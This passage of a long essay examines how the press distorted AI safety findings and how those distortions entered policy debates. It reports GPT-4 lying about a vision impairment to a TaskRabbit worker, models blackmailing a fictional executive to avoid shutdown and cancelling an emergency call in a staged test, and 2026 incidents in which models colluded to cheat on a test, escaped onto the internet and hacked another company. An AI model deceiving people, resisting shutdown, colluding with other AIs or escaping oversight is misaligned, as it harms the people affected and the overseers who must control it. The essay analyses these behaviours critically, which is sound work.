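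Most of the distortion therefore happened before the story reached any newspaper. The reporters quoted their source correctly, but they were wrong to rely on a conference summary of one man's talk.

As a thought experiment, the story illustrates outer misalignment quite well. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids three of ten strikes. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and destroying all ten sites earns 100. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, obeying scores higher. But destroying the tower and then all ten sites brings no deduction, so it still earns 100.

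The story also doesn't explain what the drone would gain by killing its operator. If the drone needs a yes before it can fire, a dead operator can't give one. The War Zone raised the possibility that the drone had somehow been able to rewrite its own rules. Otherwise the story works only if silence counts as permission, which an engineer could easily avoid. Anyone who had really built the simulation would have had to decide how the drone should treat silence, which a story can leave open.

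### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

The test of GPT-4 did take place, and it involved a real person. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran, checked whether it could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly describes one exchange. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asks if it is a robot. The model reasons that it should hide that it is one and make up an excuse, then replies that it has a vision impairment, and the worker provides the answer.

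ARC later published the transcript, with the account details removed, in Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*. It shows how much help GPT-4 had:

- The instructions told it to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee.
- The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it.
- A researcher operated the browser by hand, following GPT-4's commands, and was forgiving when these were unclear.
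- When GPT-4 met a CAPTCHA and proposed to delegate it to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker could solve it.

However, nobody told GPT-4 to lie to the worker or suggested the excuse. The false name already presented it as a person, which made a lie more likely, but the model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and came up with the vision impairment excuse on its own.

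The lie also did not help GPT-4. The worker had opened the account about forty minutes earlier and had already solved one CAPTCHA. After the lie, the worker solved a second, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip. But the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 went back to enter the solution, and the researcher decided not to bother the worker again.

Vice's headline, *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human*, has the order wrong, since GPT-4 hired the worker well before it lied. Gizmodo wrote in *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* that the model "contracted a Taskrabbit", as if it had thought of this itself. Neither outlet could have known better in March 2023, because OpenAI's summary left out GPT-4's instructions and the researcher's hint. Vice warned readers that some details were unclear and reported ARC's main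 finding, that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

The short version was still circulating in autumn 2024, when Yuval Noah Harari told it on the television programme *Morning Joe* as proof that AI can manipulate people. A host called it "terrifying". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared Harari's version with the transcript and called it "wildly misleading", but noted that it was nearly identical to OpenAI's. OpenAI had warned that the examples in its document were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular dangers, but that warning doesn't make up for leaving out the help the AI received.

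Four days after publication, Quanta corrected its article, admitting that it had mischaracterised how humans guided the model. The corrected text still attributes the test to OpenAI's researchers instead of ARC's. It also says that the researchers "interacted with the TaskRabbit on the AI's behalf", although GPT-4 composed the messages and a researcher only typed them in.

The AI Incident Database lists the exchange as *Incident 498*. This is defensible, because a real worker asked an honest question and got a false answer. But anyone counting what AI systems do in ordinary use should leave it out.

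### Blackmail in a fictional company

The first blackmail stories came from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model. In the test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the researchers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

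The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, omits that the engineer and the affair were invented, though the summary just below it mentions "a fictional test". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has a better headline, because the test did demonstrate an ability. But the article describes the emails as "about its creators", and Ynetnews made the same mistake in its headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*. The engineer was a character at a made-up company, not one of Claude's creators at Anthropic. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline, though its article said the figure "requires context".

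These articles explained that this was a test, but someone who saw only the headlines at Fortune or Ynetnews could reasonably have believed that Claude had threatened an Anthropic employee.

Later that year Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. This time the model was "Alex", which monitored a company's emails and was instructed to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive with a more global outlook was having an affair and would shut Alex down at 5 p.m. The researchers deliberately ruled out other ways to prevent the shutdown: colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the rest of the board could not be reached, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

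In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and faced only replacement by a better system with the same priorities. Each figure below comes from 100 runs:

| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
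| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

VentureBeat gave a range of 65% to 96% for "leading AI models", which fits 11 of the 16 models. The other five were between 0% and 51%.

In the most extreme scenario, which got less attention than it might have, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it more than half the time. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". It left out models that also cancelled the call when the scenario gave them no incentive to let him die, because they had probably misunderstood the situation.

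### What an artificial test can show

A staged test can show that a behaviour is possible under given conditions, and a well-designed one can also show what causes it. Anthropic ran versions of its blackmail test with no threat and no conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed anyone in them. The models therefore blackmailed in response to a threat or a goal conflict, and not whenever they came across a secret. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, a large but incomplete reduction.

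The tests can't show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the 96%, like Claude Sonnet 4's 22%, is a share of staged temptations. Suppose an email assistant gets into such a situation once in 10 million sessions, and then resorts to blackmail 96% of the time. The chance in any one session is

0.96 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.000000096,

or about one in 10 million. A single user could safely ignore that. But if people ran 100 million sessions a day, there would be nearly ten cases of blackmail every day. The same test result is compatible with a negligible problem and a serious one, depending on a number that the test doesn't measure.

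A test can find no misbehavior even in a model that sometimes misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05.

Anthropic also said that the test may read too much like a story. It put the affair and the shutdown close together, so the model may have used the affair because a writer would. Anthropic compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun that appears on stage should eventually go off. If the model was completing a plot, its behaviour would be weaker evidence of what it would do in a real office.

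To check whether Claude Opus 4 was only playing along with an obvious story, the researchers asked it to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It labelled the situation a test in 324 of 500 runs and blackmailed in about 21 of those (6.5%). It labelled the situation real in 107 runs and blackmailed in about 59 of those (55.1%). If it had only been playing along, one would expect a higher rate of blackmail in the runs it labelled a test. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, and the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups, so something else could explain part of the difference.

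### Dismissing a result because it was staged

Quanta was right about Harari's story, but it then concluded that such stories are "marketing copy". It said there is no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid being shut down, "unless, of course, we tell them to."

In a lecture in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta compared this with a test by Apollo Research, in which the researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy, added that "Nothing else matters", and then let it read an email that explained how it could copy itself. Hinton's account would be very misleading if he meant this test, but he told Quanta that he had relied on the system card for Claude 4.

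Orders to pursue a goal no matter what may explain Apollo's result, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro blackmailed someone in most runs even when they had no assigned goal. This doesn't prove that they have a will to survive. Some models reasoned that self-preservation was critical, others distrusted the description of their replacement, and Anthropic couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. In a different test, where the models faced no threat of replacement, all 16 leaked secret documents to a supposed competitor at least occasionally, so this kind of misbehaviour doesn't require the fear of shutdown that Hinton described.

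The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta that an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a body that it had to keep working by its own efforts. He may be right, but what a system cares about is a separate question from what it does. Near the end of the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that AI systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing", although she thinks the survival instinct is an illusion created by fluent language.

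The charge that such results are marketing is hard to rule out, since a frightening result can make a product look powerful, but a company can also benefit from a true result. The charge fits the CAPTCHA story better than the blackmail study. OpenAI published a version of the CAPTCHA story that made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. In the blackmail study, Anthropic tested its competitors' models beside its own, listed the weaknesses of its method and released the code so that others could check the results.

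Reporting a staged AI test as a real event is as odd as reporting a crash test as a road accident. Engineers drive a car into a wall to learn what happens to the passengers in a crash, and nobody objects to the test on the grounds that most drivers avoid walls.

### Incidents outside tests

Anthropic knew of no case of this kind in real use when it published its study in 2025. Repeating that today without the date can mislead, because AI agents did cause trouble outside tests in 2026.

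The most serious case began as a test in the spring, when OpenAI gave a group of AI models questions to measure their hacking skills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drawing on OpenAI's account, reported that the models set up a secret message board and exchanged ideas for cheating. They used it throughout May and June and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff discovered the escape and cleaned up the system, but two days later the models got out again unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked into another AI company's network in July.

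This case started as a test, but "only a test" does not describe how it ended, because the models broke into a real company that had not agreed to take part. By contrast, the model in Anthropic's blackmail test could send its threats only to invented people.

OpenAI didn't disclose every incident involving its agents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how they took over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers documented this, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI said the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared" and that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents. In September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further cases. The number of incidents that companies have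 announced is therefore a minimum.

METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's testing team, keeps a public list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It counts 25 incidents that involve both, including five in which the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all.

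These incidents refute the claim that AI misbehaves only in scenarios scripted by researchers. They don't show that the blackmail scenario is common, or that it has ever happened outside a test. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test, which is closer to reward hacking than to self-preservation. Like the tests, a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave in practice, because nobody has counted the times they stayed within their limits.

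### What studies of the news have measured

The drone, CAPTCHA and blackmail cases are famous partly because the press misreported them, so they are weak evidence of how accurate coverage usually is. Measuring that would require a systematic sample of articles. Researchers have analysed such samples, but mostly to answer other questions.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined how three leading US daily newspapers framed AI. The coverage was generally cautious and paid more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculation about the future. It was more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool were discussing it. These findings count against the idea that serious newspapers mainly publish AI horror stories. The study did not cover Vice, Ynetnews or Instagram, where much of the audience for the stories above would have seen them.

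*Less hype, more drama*, another study of three newspapers, from the University of Manchester, reached a somewhat different conclusion. It describes AI coverage as a "mediated technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power and journalists become actors too. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or to effects on the climate. The two findings are compatible, since an article can be cautious about what AI will achieve and dramatic about its dangers.

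*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker) uses human coders and software to examine who gets to speak in the news about AI and how the subject is presented. An older study, *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), records the topics, frames, risks and benefits in AI coverage by five major US newspapers from 2009 to 2018.

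These four studies coded tone, topics, frames or speakers, which a researcher can do by reading the article alone. None was designed to measure accuracy, which would also require finding the original behind each article and comparing the two. Tone is a poor substitute for that comparison. The drone story would have been just as false in a calm tone, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's report on OpenAI describes something that happened, though it is full of alarming language such as "chilling leap" and "misbehaving bots".

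In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova closely analysed a selection of UK news articles about AI as an existential risk and argued that the media help to build technological myths out of science-fiction narratives. This kind of analysis can show how such a story works, but not how often newspapers use Terminator imagery or whether it makes readers believe more of what they read.

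The drone story had its *Terminator* imagery before the newspapers covered it. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* notes that the Royal Aeronautical Society headed its own passage on the drone "Is Skynet here already?", after the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the films. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* turned the question into a statement. The War Zone changed its headline when Hamilton retracted the story, but the article's web address still describes the drone as going "full terminator". Military officers also use the comparison. In 2016, US general Paul Selva spoke of "The Terminator Conundrum".

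Comparing Hamilton's imaginary drone to Skynet changes the explanation for its attack. Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to its existence, whereas the drone attacked its operator to earn points. A reader who pictures Skynet will worry about hostile machines and probably overlook the scoring rule, which was the designers' mistake in the scenario.

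## How these distortions affect the policy debate

Campaigners, journalists and a White House adviser have all used inaccurate accounts of alignment research to argue about AI policy. There is much less evidence that these accounts persuaded anyone, and none of the cases below ends with a government decision that clearly depended on one. When a speech contains a false statement and the law then goes the speaker's way, it is easy to assume that the statement was the cause.

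A quotation is enough to show that someone used a distortion. To show that it persuaded people, researchers have to compare them with similar people who heard something else. Showing that it changed a decision is harder still, because they have to know why officials acted and what those officials would have done otherwise.

Official documents sometimes show which claims about expert opinion reached policymakers. According to a commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the Obama administration published a report on AI in 2016 that cited MIRI's papers. The report described a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and a government committee agreed. One would still need to find out whether the committee would have advised anything different if it had heard a different account.

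### What polls can show

A poll that asks people how worried they are about AI can't show whether they misunderstand what researchers believe, because someone can be worried after reading a distorted headline, an accurate one, or nothing about researchers at all. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask something like "What share of AI researchers think AI will probably cause human extinction?" and compare the answers with surveys of researchers.

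It is also easy to read too much into polls about concern over AI. In the same 2023 LessWrong discussion, one reader wrote that existing polls seemed to show people outside the tech world "much more concerned about AGI killing everyone". Yet Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people thought AI less likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause harms like bias and misinformation. Both can be true, because the reader was comparing people outside the tech world with people in it, while Hoes and Gilardi compared how likely the same people thought each kind of harm was.

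Even if a poll asked the right question and found that people who think most researchers expect extinction are more supportive of a pause in AI development, the cause would be unclear. The belief might have persuaded them, or people who already wanted a pause might remember frightening figures better.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could show 1,000 people the slogan that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction, and show another 1,000 the accurate sentence about 162 machine-learning authors. Say that 62% of the people who saw the slogan support a pause, against 59% of the others. The margin of error on that three-point difference is

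1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 points, so the experiment couldn't rule out that the distortion made no difference at all.

This design depends on showing the second group the accurate sentence. If that group saw nothing, the measured effect of the distortion would include any effect of the true finding, which is itself fairly alarming.

### The survey slogans

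The "half of AI researchers" slogan spread in 2023, during a campaign for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Max Tegmark repeated it in Time, and he was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter asking for the pause. This is good evidence that people used the slogan in a policy campaign. But the pause never happened, so there is no decision to attribute to the slogan.

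When companies did slow down three years later, they gave other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said two things had convinced him, the first being that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic then delayed part of its next model's training by six weeks. People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, but the head of an AI company can see his own models improve, so he has little need of a survey.

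The opposite slogan, that only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk, supports people who think long-term risk gets too much attention. They held that view before the slogan existed, so it gave them at most a number to cite. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" a year before the London survey behind the 3%.

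Academic papers also repeat such figures loosely. Hoes and Gilardi write that a survey of machine-learning researchers produced a median estimate of 5%, and that people now call this estimate "p(doom)", as if the whole field shared a single estimate. This error doesn't affect their experiment.

### Airstrikes and nuclear war

In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in Time that a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and tracking of every specialised chip sold. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reprints the controversial passages. If a country outside the agreement builds a large computing cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should put preventing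 extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching". He didn't write that. The airstrikes he had in mind would use conventional bombs, and the nuclear risk arises because the targeted country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky later explained that he still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

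The headline is closer to the original than the article under it is. Someone who ranks preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war does think nuclear war would be the lesser disaster. But the headline compares nuclear war with "developing advanced AI", not with extinction. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AI, built under anything like present conditions, to kill everyone, so for him developing it means extinction. A reader who doesn't know this will think he prefers nuclear war to ordinary improvements in AI.

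Vice also wrote that Yudkowsky believes stopping AI requires actions that would "inevitably cause a wider war". That prediction is Vice's own, but it is a serious objection, since an American airstrike on a Chinese data centre could easily start a war. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, and a forum reader added Israel's 2007 strike in Syria. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are little evidence of how China would respond.

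Some defenders distorted the article in the other direction. One LessWrong reader wrote that the airstrike passage was "not in any way a call for violence or even military escalation", and others compared it to normal treaty enforcement. But the passage is about countries outside the agreement, which wouldn't be breaking any promise. Yudkowsky accepted that enforcing the agreement against them would be extraordinary, because most agreements bind only the countries that sign them. A fair summary is that he wants a worldwide ban on large training runs, and wants its members to bomb data centres in countries that defy it, even if those countries never joined and even at some risk of nuclear war.

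Vice used its version to argue that Yudkowsky had invented a "fantasy problem" while police were already jailing innocent Black people because of faulty face recognition. It is hard to say whether this persuaded anybody. Several people on the two forums feared that the original article would damage the field's credibility. Another user sent it to four friends who didn't work on AI to see whether it would put people off. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, and another agreed about safeguards but found the article overwrought. However, these were only four people, and they were reacting to the original rather than Vice's version.

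The article also came up at a White House press briefing, which shows that it got attention but not that anyone acted on it. A policymaker could easily reject Yudkowsky's plan without having been misled by the nuclear retelling. One forum reader thought the plan made sense for someone who is 99% sure of doom, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like the reader, puts the risk below 20%.

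### The predictions that David Sacks said had failed

In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He wrote that these narratives had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors "in the dust" and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking each other, and different models were becoming good at different things.

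Some people did predict something like this take-off. Bostrom's 2003 paper allowed for a leap to an unrivalled superintelligence within days, but only after AI had reached human level, which it hadn't done by August 2025. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast with dates, came out four months before Sacks's post. It put the take-off in 2027, and its lead author thought 2028 a better guess, so the prediction could not yet have failed when Sacks wrote.

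Sacks also attributed the take-off to "doomers" in general. Researchers who fear a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen, and some expect a gradual loss of control among many competing systems.

His evidence still counts for something. Suppose someone had thought there was a 30% chance that one company would eventually pull far ahead, and that if this was going to happen, there was a 20% chance it would already be visible by August 2025. Seeing no such lead should reduce the 30% to

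(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26.

That is a reason to worry slightly less about a runaway leader, and a long way from a refutation.

Sacks was more careful further on, where he said the AI race is "highly dynamic so this could change", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing vigorously. Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, sees the same competition as part of the danger, because commercial pressure can start a "race to the bottom" on safety. So the evidence that no company had pulled ahead doesn't show whether people were safer.

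Academic critics have also made the forecasts sound firmer than they were. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This leaves out the *AI 2027* team's doubts about the speed of their scenario and the "if" in the book's title. Presenting a scenario and a conditional claim as confident forecasts makes both much easier to declare wrong.

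Of the cases here, this one could most plausibly have influenced a decision, because the person making the claim was advising the president. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a critical blog post, describes the dismissal of near-term AGI as an apparent White House position. It quotes another official, Sriram Krishnan, as calling the idea "disproven", and complains that people use such claims to justify making policy as if AGI were decades away.

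It is doubtful that the failed-predictions claim led the administration to favour lighter regulation, because Trump had already revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, seven months before Sacks's post. The administration also had other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks equated calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance, a view someone can hold whatever they think about take-off. Trump did sign an order to curtail state AI laws after the post, but the claim led to that order only if he wouldn't have signed it had Sacks still expected a take-off.

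### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules, or the officials who enforce them, end up serving the companies they should restrain. Sacks made this charge against Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law on the most capable "frontier" models. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the government could block a training run as well as a release, which comes close to requiring a licence to train.

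According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks objected that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that startups can't. Hypothetically, if testing and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, while a company with $40 million would pay half.

The capture argument gets stronger from there, and it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. A leading company may already do much of what the law would demand. Anthropic has embedded evaluators and a 14-day version of the waiting period, so complying would be easier for it than for a competitor starting from nothing. A law that slows everyone down also tends to protect whoever is ahead. And a company that helps write the rules can, in good faith, mistake its own way of working for the only responsible one.

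A law's compute threshold also affects which companies it covers. In October 2026 Sacks complained about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times as much. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the same budget buys twice as much computation each year, a startup that now trains its models with 10^24 FLOPs will cross the threshold in about 3.3 years (a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings) without getting any closer to the frontier.

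But this is an argument for moving the line. Sacks more or less granted this when he wrote in his October post that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Moving it also has a drawback, because smaller models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards.

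Parts of Amodei's plan fit the capture story badly. Parekh reports that it would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that followed the rules could still be sued. A company that only wanted protection would presumably ask for one national standard and a shield against liability. It would also be reluctant to let an agency stop its training runs. Anthropic could still gain from the plan if it lost some freedom but its rivals lost more. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) offers the reply that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

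Amodei's request for a law is poor evidence of his motives either way. He argues that only a law can make every company comply. A company that sincerely wants to slow down would want its competitors to slow down too, to avoid falling behind, but so would a company that only wants to protect its lead.

Critics who accuse companies such as Anthropic of using concern about AI risk to win favourable rules distort the history when they claim that the companies invented the concern. People were working on the problem years before any of these companies existed. The companies can still profit from it, so a legislator has to examine separately whether the danger is real and whether the proposed rules suit Anthropic. Both may be true.

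Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. His summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also objects that bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a model for AI evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He was responding to the September essay, and the November plan does ask for government powers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks sees the danger of capture as a reason to have fewer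 rules, while Karpf and Noah see it as a reason for someone other than the AI companies to write them.

Friendlier accounts have also distorted Amodei's plan. VandeHei and Allen's column is headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", but in the essay it describes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The column lists his proposals correctly, but someone who opposes a halt and reads only the headline will think Amodei disagrees with them.

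Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. It is unclear how much the capture charge contributed to this. Distrust of AI leaders may have played a part, since Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with them and had come to see them as a political liability. But within days of the essay, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had already described Trump and Congress as in no rush to act. Congress is also slow to act on most issues, and there was an election in November.

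Better evidence may come in 2027. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. If its drafters raise the computing threshold or exempt small developers, and say in hearings that they did so to prevent regulatory capture, the argument will have changed a decision. That would be a sensible use of the argument, and no one would have to believe that the companies made up the danger.

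### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction claim has reached legislators. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords thought catastrophic risks less likely but didn't rule them out.

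The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is true only if such talk has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that effect draws attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weaknesses in both steps. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may well have caused the worry about extinction too. The paper accepts that distraction could happen in some cases, as when executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, or when people talk only about imaginary future systems and play down what AI does now.

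Hoes and Gilardi tested a narrower claim about public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

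Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As one would expect, the existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of *present* harms should have fallen:

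| Study | Rating of present harms | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
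| 2 | impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three of the p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the values to account for this.

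Six of the seven effects are increases, although only one is statistically clear. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The distraction claim predicts such a drop, but the third study, which was larger, didn't replicate it. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that its result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least just after people have read five headlines.

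Supporters of existential-risk work have made too much of Hoes's experiments. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". She checked whether headlines about existential risk make individuals less concerned about present harms, while many critics are worried about institutions. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and then gives three of them to extinction. Its members may care about present harms as much as before, but those harms get three fewer hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a fairer reading, that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

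The experiments also don't measure the effect of distortions, because Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines on different subjects rather than accurate headlines with inaccurate ones. They didn't test the effect of calling a speaker a "doomer" either. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same policy argument and describing the speaker as a "doomer" to only one group.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have "not produced sustained mobilization", and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that the results support this. However, people who are concerned about AI may not support a particular law, and their concern is even less likely to decide a legislator's vote.

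Both studies cast doubt on another of Sacks's claims. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Eva Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which the headline describes as a $1 billion plot. In September 2026 he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If campaigns about extinction had created this dislike, one would expect extinction to rank near the top of people's worries. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms more likely, even just after reading five headlines about the end of humanity.

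## How these distortions affect who joins the field

Caricatures of alignment research probably keep some able people out of the field, and alarm about AI probably brings others in. Nobody has measured either effect. Applications to one of the main training programmes have grown enormously, so there is no general shortage of interest, but application figures don't include people who were put off applying.

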